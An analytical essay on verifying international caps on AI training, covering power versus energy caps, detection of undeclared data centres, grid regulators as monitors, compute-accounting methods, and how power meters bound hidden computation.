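A power cap needs an averaging period. Thousands of chips in a training run pause and restart together, so a site's power can jump within seconds, and a limit that applied at every instant would penalise harmless spikes. Utilities usually average large customers' demand over 15 or 30 minutes, which smooths out the spikes. A longer period gives the operator more freedom to vary the site's power. If the cap is a daily average of 100 megawatts, for example, a site can run at 200 megawatts for 12 hours and shut down for the other 12.

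Batteries matter more when the measurement period is short. A 100-megawatt-hour battery could supply the halls with an extra 50 megawatts for two hours while the grid meter still read 100 megawatts. Over a week, the same battery can change the halls' total energy use by at most one full charge, about 0.6% of the 16,800 megawatt-hours that the site may use. A monitor that can't meter the batteries should check a weekly total as well as the 15-minute averages.

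If the averaging period is a whole quarter, the cap becomes a limit on energy. A site that draws 100 megawatts for the quarter's 2,190 hours uses 219,000 megawatt-hours. With an energy cap of that size, an operator could build a 400-megawatt site, use the whole allowance in 23 days and finish a training run about four times as fast. A 100-megawatt power cap allows the same total, but the operator needs the full quarter to use it.

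A power cap therefore suits a government that wants to slow AI development, and it also limits energy use over any fixed period. An energy cap does not limit power, and it gives an operator a reason to build a much larger site, which could run continuously at four times the permitted average if the agreement collapsed. An energy cap is still useful alongside a power cap if the government wants less computing than continuous operation at the power limit would allow. The government could, for example, set limits of 100 megawatts and 150,000 megawatt-hours a quarter.

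### The split between cooling and computing

Suppose that sealed meters on every feed show a site using exactly 100 megawatts. The site complies with a 100-megawatt cap, but the reading is consistent with very different amounts of computing:

| | Inefficient cooling | Efficient cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Metered total | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Cooling and other overhead | 33 MW | 9 MW |
| Computing halls | 67 MW | 91 MW |
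| H100s running, with their share of the server | 52,000 | 71,000 |

Engineers describe the split with *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. The first site's PUE is 1.5 and the second's is 1.1, so the second runs 36% more chips on the same electricity.

The split doesn't matter for a cap on the site's total power. If the government instead limited computing to 80 megawatts, the first site would comply and the second would not. The monitor would need the meters on the hall feeds to tell them apart, and a rule about what counts as computing. Fans inside the servers draw their power through the hall meter, but the pumps of a liquid-cooling system may not. If they don't, an operator could replace fans with pumps and add chips without raising the hall reading.

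A cap on total power avoids this dispute and gives operators a reason to cool efficiently. Even perfect cooling would let the first site run only 50% more chips, a small gain compared with that from newer chips.

### Sites that nobody declared

A state could keep 20 data centres within their limits and hide a twenty-first in a disused factory. The monitor needs evidence other than meter readings to show that no such site exists.

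Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that outsiders can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts by satellite, which they equate with 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres, which is all the space 10,000 H100s need.

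| Size | Visible cooling equipment | What has a similar power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s (10 MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Several hundred other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, factories |
| 1,000 H100s (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Thousands of data centres, hospitals, cold stores |
| 100 H100s (0.1 MW) | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial customers |

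The 10-megawatt figure comes from one test, in which an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence for an exact limit. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The test didn't include data centres that anyone was trying to hide.

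Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared imaging especially promising against concealment, because computing hardware gives off heat that is hard to mask. They add that an operator might still mask the heat by building underground or pumping it into a large body of water. Vibration and sound sensors might pick up an underground site's cooling machinery, but someone has to place them nearby, so they help only when a site is already suspected.

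Grid records can help where satellite images are ambiguous. Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings don't. A 10-megawatt load stands out in a utility's records, but it could also belong to one of the 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the US, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts, or to one of the country's many factories that run around the clock. A determined operator can hide the load by generating its own power or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

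A monitor would find it hard to get the records from a rival state because they show where important sites are. Harack and colleagues suggest that a secure computing system could compare the state's declared grid with the monitor's own estimates and reveal only the discrepancies. They caution that either side might still learn secrets from the comparison. For example, the monitor could design its questions to map the grid, and the other state could work out from the questions how much the monitor already knew.

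Chip tracking does not depend on the size of the building, because the monitor can compare the number of chips made with the number in declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to their owners, but it located the buildings for only 15% of the total, in a search limited to large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

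A million H100s would need about 1.3 gigawatts. They would be hard to hide in one place, but satellites might miss them if they were split among 130 buildings drawing just under 10 megawatts each. Whether the chips could work together on one model depends on how well developers learn to train across distant sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that such training will lose little efficiency.

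Whistleblowers can reveal a site of any size, though a small one employs fewer people who might talk. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people shared $83 million for exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. A state hiding a data centre can keep the staff from contacting outsiders, so Wasil and colleagues recommend that inspectors interview employees regularly and in person.

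Even with all these methods combined, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A 10-megawatt site full of H100s, which is near the lower end of that range, would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about four days at 40% utilisation. The amount of cooling equipment a site needs depends on how much heat it produces, so the smallest site that satellites can detect will probably stay near 10 megawatts as chips improve. With Vera Rubin racks, a site of that size would have the total processing performance of 40,000 to 48,000 H100s.

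Undeclared sites therefore matter much less for some caps than for others. Missing one 10-megawatt building does little harm if the cap is meant to stop anyone from running a gigawatt-scale data centre, but it may be enough to defeat a cap meant to prevent a single moderate training run. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would need to search for undeclared sites only at the start of an agreement. Tracking chips seems a better use of effort than repeated searches, since a handful of companies make the chips and there are millions of buildings to search.

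### Grid operators as monitors

Grid operators and energy regulators are obvious candidates to check a power cap. They already meter large customers, can set conditions before a site connects, and have engineers who would notice an unexplained load. They can also act quickly. On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by pausing approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. By 28 November there was no public sign that it had lifted the pause.

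Texas is also setting up much of the paperwork that a power cap would need. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the state's Public Utility Commission adopted connection standards for large users in September, after dropping a non-refundable fee and extending some deadlines. In November the commission's staff proposed a standard contract that would record each customer's peak demand, require data on the customer's energy and water use, and allow ERCOT and the commission to conduct audits. Comments are open until 14 December.

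Such a contract would give the regulator a megawatt figure for each site and a way to check it. But the contract is meant to pay for power lines, so it bases a minimum bill on the agreed peak. That discourages customers from asking for more power than they need, but it doesn't encourage them to use less.

The records are also less informative before a site is built. In August ERCOT's queue contained requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first group study of large users. A monitor that treated the queue as a list of future data centres would greatly overestimate how much developers would build.

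On-site generation is the most serious practical objection to using grid operators. When a large customer wants to share a site with an existing power plant, the Public Utility Commission of Texas can approve the arrangement, attach conditions or refuse it, after a study by ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas. Utility Dive reports that in one case the commission required an AI data centre sharing a site with a wind farm to be able to shut down quickly. ERCOT is to give 60 minutes' notice where practicable. The companies objected that taking the whole site offline was disproportionate.

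These powers depend on a connection to the grid. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT has said that data centres with no grid connection would generally fall outside its process, though they may still have to register with the commission. For a cap to cover them, a law would have to extend metering and inspection to private generators. Otherwise the cap would give operators a reason to leave the grid.

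In the PJM region, regulators have gained information faster than control. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to reform its rules on customers' own generation above a size threshold (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff*, 2025). JD Supra's *FERC's New Order on Data Center Co-Location* predicts that the owners of the power lines will install new metering for data centres beside power plants. PJM was due to open a Large Load Registry on 12 October 2026, in which utilities must report customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site.

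But FERC rejected PJM's plan to make large new users secure extra power or risk being the first to lose supply in an emergency. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that FERC left such decisions to the states. RTO Insider reports that FERC also denied a complaint seeking to establish PJM's authority to reject large loads.

Federal agencies disagree about how far federal powers extend. Akin's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location* contrasts FERC's reluctance to claim authority over connecting retail customers with the Department of Energy's position that connecting large loads to the transmission system "falls squarely" within FERC's jurisdiction. All these powers concern reliability and cost. A regulator that used them to slow AI development would probably face a court challenge, so a power cap should have its own legal basis.

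Grid operators would also struggle to check a cap that exempts some kinds of computing, since they can't see the workload. A utility can attach conditions to a type of computing. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate tariff for cryptocurrency mining and can charge customers differently if it finds them mining after they requested power for another use. Such conditions are easier to apply to a mine, which does little else, than to an AI data centre, which can train models in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon.

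Another disadvantage of relying on the grid operator, in an agreement between rival states, is that it answers to the government whose compliance is in doubt. The other state would have no reason to accept the operator's figures without testing the meters or installing its own.

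## Accounting rules that rely on values the monitor cannot see

A monitor can check a power cap with meters alone, because the cap is on electricity. Checking a cap on training compute requires a calculation, and the operator supplies some of the numbers. The usual calculation is *compute accounting*, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as verifying how much AI compute an operator used and checking that declared work accounts for a high fraction of it. The *residual* is the compute that no confirmed declaration explains. If it is small enough, the operator can't have done much secret work at that site.

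### The calculation step by step

Suppose the operator of a site with 10,000 H100s declares only one training run, which used 10²⁵ model FLOP over 30 days. The run is approved under an agreement that forbids any other above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training.

The monitor first estimates the total compute the chips could have performed. Ten thousand chips running for 720 hours make 7.2 million chip-hours, enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the H100's 16-bit peak. The monitor then confirms the declared run, for instance by re-executing a sample of it, and subtracts the run's compute from the total. It compares the remainder with the smallest violation that matters, which here is a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

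At 50% utilisation, a run of that size takes about 560,000 chip-hours, or 8% of the site's total. The monitor therefore has to account for at least 92% of the chip-hours. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same secret run would take less than 1% of the total, so the monitor would have to account for more than 99%.

A residual of 4 × 10²³ FLOP is too small to exceed the limit by itself, but three sites with that residual could together exceed it, and so could one site with the same residual three months in a row. The monitor therefore has to keep a running total of residuals for each operator.

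The subtraction is difficult because the monitor measures the site's activity in chip-hours or joules, while the operator declares its work in model FLOP. Converting one into the other requires values that the monitor doesn't see.

| Input | How the monitor gets it | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Reads it | Chips outside the declared halls |
| Hours each chip was active | Reads it, from sealed meters on each server's power supply | A slow chip and an idle one can look alike |
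| Peak speed | Infers it from published specifications | A chip maker from the operator's country might understate it |
| Model FLOP of declared work | Confirms the declaration from code and re-execution | The operator may pad the work |
| Utilisation, or the amount of repeated work | Is told it, or assumes it | The operator influences it |
| Smallest violation that matters | Takes it from the agreement | Better algorithms make smaller runs matter |

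For the peak speed, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips, or taking a few apart layer by layer and scanning them.

Padding is a problem particular to compute accounting. An operator usually wants a capped activity to look small, but here it benefits from overstating its permitted work, because that work uses up the chip-hours the monitor wants explained. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. An operator could claim to have run the same job more times than it did, or submit code full of useless calculations that it never ran. It could also declare that a model answered many questions when it had a way to predict the answers using less compute. The monitor can look for duplicate jobs, inspect the code and ask the operator to reproduce a calculation's intermediate results. Baker and colleagues consider the useless calculations the hardest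 to catch.

AI chips can also run non-AI work, such as scientific simulations, which the monitor's tests for AI programs may not recognise. The operator could move this work to other kinds of chip. If it stays on AI chips, it is counted in the residual unless the two sides have a separate way to confirm it.

### Repeated work and secret work

In training, a model processes a batch of data in a *forward pass*, then works back through its layers in a *backward pass* to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called *activations*, which chips often recompute rather than store to save memory.

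*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, estimates that a forward pass takes roughly two operations per model parameter for each piece of text, and a backward pass takes four. Repeating every forward pass once would raise the total by a third, from six operations to eight. Crashes add more repeated work, but probably not much. The study cites an estimate that chip failures every three hours reduced utilisation in Meta's Llama 3 training by only about 1%.

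Suppose that the invented site executed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for its declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The factor of 1.5 is made up and rather high, but it makes the problem easy to see. Two operators could produce exactly the same readings:

| | Honest operator | Dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Declared run | 10²⁵ model FLOP | 10²⁵ model FLOP |
| Chip-hours spent on it | 7.2 million | 4.8 million |
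| Repeated work | 5 × 10²⁴ operations | None |
| Secret training run | None | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.4 million chip-hours |
| Total executed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Total chip-hours | 7.2 million | 7.2 million |

The second operator trained a secret model five times the permitted size. Its chips were as busy as the honest operator's, and both operators can truthfully show that they completed the declared run.

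Engineers calculate utilisation from either hardware operations or model FLOP. Both sites have a hardware utilisation of about 58%. Model utilisation is only 39% at the honest operator's site but 58% at the dishonest one's, near the top of the 20 to 60% range that Erben and colleagues consider typical. Cheating on this scale would therefore take good engineers and enough memory to store the activations, which a state determined to cheat could plausibly have.

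Re-executing part of the declared run shows how much work the submitted code repeats. This alone doesn't establish how much work the original run repeated, because the operator could submit that code but run a version that repeats less.

### Three ways to do the accounts

Baker and colleagues describe three methods, which differ in what the monitor measures and assumes. All three use sensors outside the chips, so they don't depend on the chips' own counters.

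**Option A: assume that the declared work ran efficiently.** The monitor counts active chip-hours and works out how many of them the declared run should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed model utilisation)

An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour in 16-bit arithmetic. If the monitor assumes 50% utilisation, the declared run accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours and leaves 1.6 million (22%) unaccounted for, enough for a secret run of 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same utilisation. The monitor would therefore wrongly suspect the honest operator. It would also underestimate the dishonest operator's secret run, which used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because that operator achieved more than 50% utilisation.

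If the monitor assumed 60%, that figure would cover the dishonest operator's run, but the honest operator could not explain 35% of its chip-hours. If the monitor instead accepted the 39% that both operators would claim, the residual would be zero and the secret run would go undetected. The monitor must also account for the number format, because a secret run in 8-bit arithmetic could get twice as many operations from the same chip-hours.

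Baker and colleagues propose estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice for the declared kind of work, using similar runs or a theoretical model. They would also let the monitor help honest operators reach it, possibly with compensation. The drawback between rivals is that the monitor would be teaching the other side to use its chips better.

**Option B: estimate the operations executed, and limit the repeated share.** The monitor estimates hardware operations from the chips' power draw, multiplying the power at each moment by the operations the chips should perform per joule and adding up the results. It then credits the operator with the declared model FLOP times an allowed ratio:

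hardware operations accounted for = declared model FLOP × allowed ratio of hardware operations to model FLOP

Suppose the power reading correctly gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. With a ratio of 1, the most cautious choice, both operators have a residual of 5 × 10²⁴. With a ratio of 1.5, neither has a residual. The monitor can avoid false alarms only if the agreement also forbids operators from exceeding the ratio, in which case the honest operator would have to repeat less work.

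This option depends heavily on the conversion from power to operations. A 10% error in the estimate is 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the secret run the monitor is trying to detect. Besides the number format and clock speed, the conversion depends on memory traffic, temperature and wear. Baker and colleagues think the monitor might only be able to produce several possible operation counts for each chip, such as one if it was training a model and another if it was answering questions.

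They show how an operator could exploit such a menu. Suppose one server could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another could have done 200 of job A or 100 of job B. The operator reports running A on the first server and B on the second, for a total of 200 operations. In fact it ran B on the first and A on the second, for a total of 400, and hid half of the work. The monitor can require operators to assign jobs to the machines that run them most efficiently, which puts the false account against the rules and places little burden on an honest operator.

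**Option C: recognise the work by its physical signature.** The monitor again counts active chip-hours, but it accepts only those in which power draw, data traffic or other measurements match what it expects from a confirmed job. It can learn what to expect by running the job on similar hardware that it trusts.

This treats the honest operator best, because repeated work is part of the expected pattern. If the monitor recognises 97% of the site's chip-hours, the remaining 3% could perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP at 50% utilisation, which is safely below the limit. The dishonest operator's secret run would stand out if it looked different from the declared run. But the monitor could accept the secret chip-hours as part of the declared run if the operator trained a very similar model, or shortened the declared run without changing its pattern.

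| Method | Honest operator's residual | Dishonest operator's residual |
|---|---|---|
| A, assuming 50% model utilisation | 1.6 million chip-hours | 1.6 million chip-hours |
| B, ratio of 1 | 5 × 10²⁴ operations | 5 × 10²⁴ operations |
| B, ratio of 1.5 | None | None |
| C, recognising 97% of known work | 0.2 million chip-hours | From 0.2 million chip-hours, if the secret run looks the same, to about 2.5 million |

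Only the last method can tell the two operators apart, and nobody has shown that it works against an opponent who imitates the expected pattern. Baker and colleagues suggest combining it with the first method, since a software change that raised utilisation above the assumed value might also alter the signature. The first two methods don't combine well for training, because Option A assumes that operators get the most model FLOP from their chips, which usually means repeating some work, while the most cautious version of Option B assumes that they repeat none.

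Answering users' questions involves no backward pass and normally no repeated work. A site that only serves customers would therefore lose little by accepting a ratio of 1, so Option B suits it much better than it suits a training site.

### The European Union's estimates

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a model's provider has extra duties, is already in force, and its inputs fall into the same categories. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways to estimate the figure. A provider can start from the hardware:

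C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed and U their average utilisation. For many language models it can start from the design instead:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of *tokens* (short pieces of text) it trained on. The 6 comes from the forward and backward passes.

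| Input | Where it comes from | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| N, chips | Provider | Cloud provider, or an inspector on site |
| L, duration | Provider | Cloud provider, or a monitor with a power meter |
| H, peak speed | Chip maker's specifications; the provider chooses the number format | Someone who can see the code |
| U, utilisation | Provider | Nobody outside, for now |
| P, parameters | Provider | Someone with access to the model |
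| D, tokens | Provider | Someone with access to the training records |

Compute estimates depend heavily on U, as one of the European Commission's own examples shows. A model used 370,000 H100 chip-hours, according to its developer's description, and the Commission assumed 50% utilisation to get 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Over the typical range of 20 to 60%, the estimate would run from 2.6 × 10²³ to 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

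The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, and the provider uses its "best judgement" to decide whether its estimate is within that margin. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have followed the guidelines and still used 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainty.

They also exclude operations spent recalculating activations to save memory. The hypothetical run would therefore count as 10²⁵ FLOP, although the chips executed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A provider that derived U from the operations its chips executed would have to subtract the repeated work, using records that only it has. It is unclear from the formula which kind of utilisation U is, and in this example the choice changes the result by more than the 30% margin.

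Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make false reporting risky, which may be enough for a rule that only triggers further duties. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, so an error on one of them would probably matter little. A treaty that banned runs above 10²⁵ FLOP could not rely on self-reporting, because the party calculating the figure would have the most to gain from understating it.

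Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them. The two usually agree well when the inputs are known, and they differ by at most about a factor of two even when outsiders have to guess some inputs. The comparison would catch honest mistakes and inconsistent false reports. But a provider that wanted to hide half of a run could report half the duration and half the tokens, and its two estimates would still match. The check is much stronger if one of the inputs comes from someone else, such as a cloud provider that knows how many chips the developer rented and for how long.

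If they had to choose, Erben and colleagues would have regulators use the hardware estimate, which is simple and reveals less about the model's design. But a regulator can't tell from a hardware total which technique used which operations. They therefore advise against definitions that exclude particular techniques, though their own definition excludes discarded experiments. The Commission's guidelines list six kinds of excluded compute, including the training of a larger model from which a smaller one learns. A regulator that measured only chips, hours and utilisation could not deduct any of them without the provider's help.

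The records are also a practical problem. At a site with 100,000 chips, Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and they suggest accepting averages instead of a separate log for each chip. Averages are reasonable for a busy regulator, but a monitor that suspects a secret run on 5% of the chips needs the individual logs.

Other proposed checks don't depend on the provider's calculations. A regulator could investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, keep a register of large clusters, and protect employees who report violations. The performance test would flag a model built by brilliant engineers as readily as one with a falsified report, so a flag would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove much by itself.

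### Deciding what counts

The recomputation problem largely disappears if the law counts all the work that chips execute. Casper and colleagues recommend this to stop developers from moving work into exempt categories, and they criticise industry guidelines that leave out recomputation and discarded branches of development. Under their principles, the invented run counts as 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The honest operator has no unexplained gap, because the law no longer distinguishes repeated work from other work on the project. The dishonest operator still has to attribute its secret run to something, but if it claims the extra work was recomputation, that work counts toward the declared run's total.

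Under this definition, the monitor still would not detect the secret run, but the lie could push the declared run over its own limit if it were already close. The definition also moves the legal quantity closer to one that the monitor can estimate from outside. The main objection is that two developers could train identical models and get different totals because one had less memory. A limit meant to track a model's danger would then be slightly unfair to developers with worse hardware, but this seems acceptable if the limit has to be verifiable.

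Other parts of the proposal are harder for an outsider to check. To avoid discouraging work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, Casper and colleagues would exempt it. To check this exemption, the monitor would have to know the purpose of the computation, which no instrument can measure. Casper and colleagues would require a detailed justification in an itemised report that auditors can examine.

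The proposed rules also exempt models and data that anyone can download, because their history is often impossible to establish. A developer could abuse this exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then continuing to train it. The suggested remedy is to count anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so, and a monitor can easily check release dates.

Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable. For instance, a developer that pays to use another company's model rarely knows how much compute its requests used, but it knows what it paid, and an auditor can inspect the invoice. They therefore recommend a separate threshold for cost, which would catch some projects that appear small in FLOP.

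### Repairs and what they cost

If a rule depends on a value the monitor cannot see, the drafter has several ways to deal with it. Each leaves someone worse off because of the uncertainty, usually the honest operator.

The simplest rule is to put the burden of proof on the operator, as Scher and Thiergart do, so that the monitor doesn't need to prove what the residual was used for. They warn, though, that showing the residual is too small for a violation is hard with most methods of classifying work. An operator that refuses to cooperate can be treated as a violator, which Baker and colleagues note is the presumption in nuclear non-proliferation. But the honest operator in the example would fail under Option A with a 50% assumption, and an agreement probably won't last if honest parties are regularly accused of violating it. The operator could pass by reorganising its software or revealing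 more of its code, but both would be burdensome.

A drafter can also write the rule so that idle chips count as used. The monitor then multiplies installed chips by the hours in the period and doesn't have to tell an idle chip from a slow one. If 5% of the invented site's chips were broken, the operator would have to account for 360,000 chip-hours in which nothing happened. At 50% utilisation, those hours would count as 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly two-thirds of the smallest violation. The operator could reduce this amount by handing broken chips to the monitor for sealed storage. The rule is a small burden at sites that run almost all the time and a large one where demand varies.

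A third repair is to limit repeated work, as Option B does. If the agreement allows a ratio of 1.1, the invented site may execute at most 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations for its declared run. The monitor doesn't have to decide whether an excess was recomputation or something worse, since both are violations. An operator that repeated nothing could still hide 10²⁴ operations within the allowance, which equals the limit in the example. A site with a declared run ten times as large would need a ratio of 1.01 to keep the amount it could hide the same. Baker and colleagues expect that banning repeated work would make training substantially less efficient.

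The last repair is to replace the real value with an agreed, fixed one. Both sides could agree to count every H100 chip-hour as 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, half the 16-bit peak, whatever the chip did. The monitor then needs only the number of chips and the hours. The count will be too high for operators that get less from their chips and too low for those that get more. Erben and colleagues suggest a similar but narrower rule for chips shared by several jobs in different number formats: the regulator should assume the shortest format, which gives the highest peak speed.

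### Agreed warhead numbers in the START treaties

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 nuclear warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers. Each side could count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. The treaty therefore assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. A Soviet SS-18 counted as ten and an American Minuteman III as three, regardless of how many they carried.

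Each side had watched the other's missile tests, so it had independent evidence of how many warheads a missile could carry. Inspectors could also examine a limited number of missiles each year to check that none carried more warheads than its assigned number. For missiles, the agreed value was therefore an upper bound that the monitor could test, though the actual number was often lower. In mid-2009, START's rules attributed about 5,900 warheads to the United States, which by its own count had deployed about 2,100. Part of the difference came from missiles that carried fewer warheads than their assigned number, and part from launchers that no longer held missiles but still counted because they had not been destroyed in the agreed way.

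START's rule for bombers was much more generous. It counted a bomber as one warhead if it carried only bombs and short-range missiles. The first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, and the first 180 Soviet ones as eight. New START, signed in 2010, replaced the assigned numbers for missiles with the actual number of warheads on each missile, which inspectors checked by sampling, but it counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead.

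| Bomber | Counted under START | Counted under New START | Nuclear weapons it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| American B-52H | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| American B-2 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Soviet or Russian Tu-95MS, smaller load | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Soviet or Russian Tu-95MS, larger load | 8 | 1 | 16 |

The negotiators knew these numbers were wrong. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, so both sides considered them less useful for a surprise attack than missiles and were willing to undercount their weapons. By the time of New START, neither side routinely kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an inspector who counted the loaded weapons would have found none. Undercounting still allowed a country to add weapons to its bombers without raising its official total.

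A compute agreement would need a similar list, with a number of operations per chip-hour for each type of chip and a procedure for adding new types. The number should be an upper bound, as it was for missiles under START. If the parties used the H100's 16-bit peak and ruled out faster formats, they would count 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations for the invented site over its 30 days, far more than either operator performed. At half the peak, they would count 1.3 × 10²⁵, and the operator that reached 58% would have performed about 2.2 × 10²⁴ uncounted operations, enough for two forbidden runs. The higher value is safer, but because it overcounts, the cap has to be high enough for honest operators to accept.

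## How far a power meter can limit hidden computation

Option B, in which the monitor converts power into operations, is difficult because the monitor doesn't know how much energy each operation took. But the monitor may not need an exact count. If it has already confirmed the work that the operator declared, it only needs to know how much other work the chips could have done without raising the power reading above what the declared work might explain. If that amount were a few percent of the site's capacity, an electricity meter would be a good safeguard against secret training runs.

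In a 2026 preprint, Kimpson and colleagues calculated the *hidden-compute bound*, β, for NVIDIA's A100. β is the largest amount of undeclared work that a power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of the work the machine could have done over the same period at its peak speed in the declared number format. They put the worst case at 1.16, which is more than the machine's nominal capacity. That figure assumes a perfect meter and a monitor that has confirmed both the declared work and its number format.

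### Why the energy per operation varies

The calculation starts from the same line as before:

P = rF + P₀

The meter shows only P.

Most of r, the energy per operation, goes into switching. A wire inside the chip carries a high or a low voltage, which stands for a 1 or a 0, and changing it takes energy. The cost of an operation therefore depends on how many wires change and on the supply voltage. It doesn't depend directly on how fast the operations run. Kimpson and colleagues divide the variation into four factors, all under the operator's control:

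| Factor | Range | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers | 13.5 |
| Data values | Constantly changing bits to all zeros | 1.88 |
| Memory location | Main memory to the chip's own cache | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | About 10% either side of normal | About 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

The number format matters most, because a circuit that multiplies long numbers switches many more wires than one that multiplies short ones. The three measured factors multiply to 26.5, close to the 25-fold range on the A100 when all three varied together.

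A chip's power draw also depends on the data, even when the number of multiplications stays the same. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues tested this on an A100 in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) by multiplying 16,384 × 16,384 matrices. The chip drew about 239 watts when all the entries in a matrix were the same and about 398 watts, almost its rated maximum, when they were random. The random case also ran 4% slower, so each operation took about 74% more energy.

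This happens because a multiplier that receives the same inputs repeatedly has few wires to switch. Power depends more on how the values change from one step to the next than on the values themselves. Bhalachandra and colleagues found that multiplying a matrix of half zeros and half random numbers could draw as much power as multiplying a completely random one if the zeros and random numbers were evenly mixed. A monitor that knew which numbers the chip had multiplied, but not their order, therefore couldn't work out the exact energy used.

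Other chips show the same effect. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a paper on software for training language models, cites tests by Gregersen and colleagues on the A100, H100, V100 and RTX 6000, in which the choice of data changed power by nearly 40%. In their main A100 tests, the running time stayed the same to within microseconds, so timing the work as well as metering it would not have revealed the change.

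Fetching a number from main memory takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip. This difference barely affected the A100 measurements, because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. Work that uses each number only once or twice would probably show a much wider range than 4%.

Switching energy rises with the square of voltage, so going from 10% below the nominal voltage to 10% above it multiplies the energy by (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5. Chips adjust their voltage along with their clock speed, and the operator can influence both.

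### The energy a monitor has to tolerate

Over any period, the energy at the meter has three parts:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

The monitor knows the total energy used and the number of declared operations. It knows the energy per operation and the overhead only as ranges, which it can measure on similar chips in a laboratory.

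Hidden work adds energy, so only a high reading is suspicious. To avoid accusing honest operators, the monitor can raise the alarm only when the total exceeds the most energy that honest work could have used. That threshold is the maximum energy for the declared work plus the maximum for overhead.

The declared work may have used much less than this. At the bottom of both ranges, the gap below the alarm level is:

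tolerated energy = declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) + (highest − lowest overhead)

The monitor can't tell whether the tolerated energy went into honest or hidden work. To be safe, it has to assume that all of the energy went into hidden work, at the lowest energy per operation the hardware allows. Dividing the tolerated energy by that lowest figure gives the largest possible number of hidden operations.

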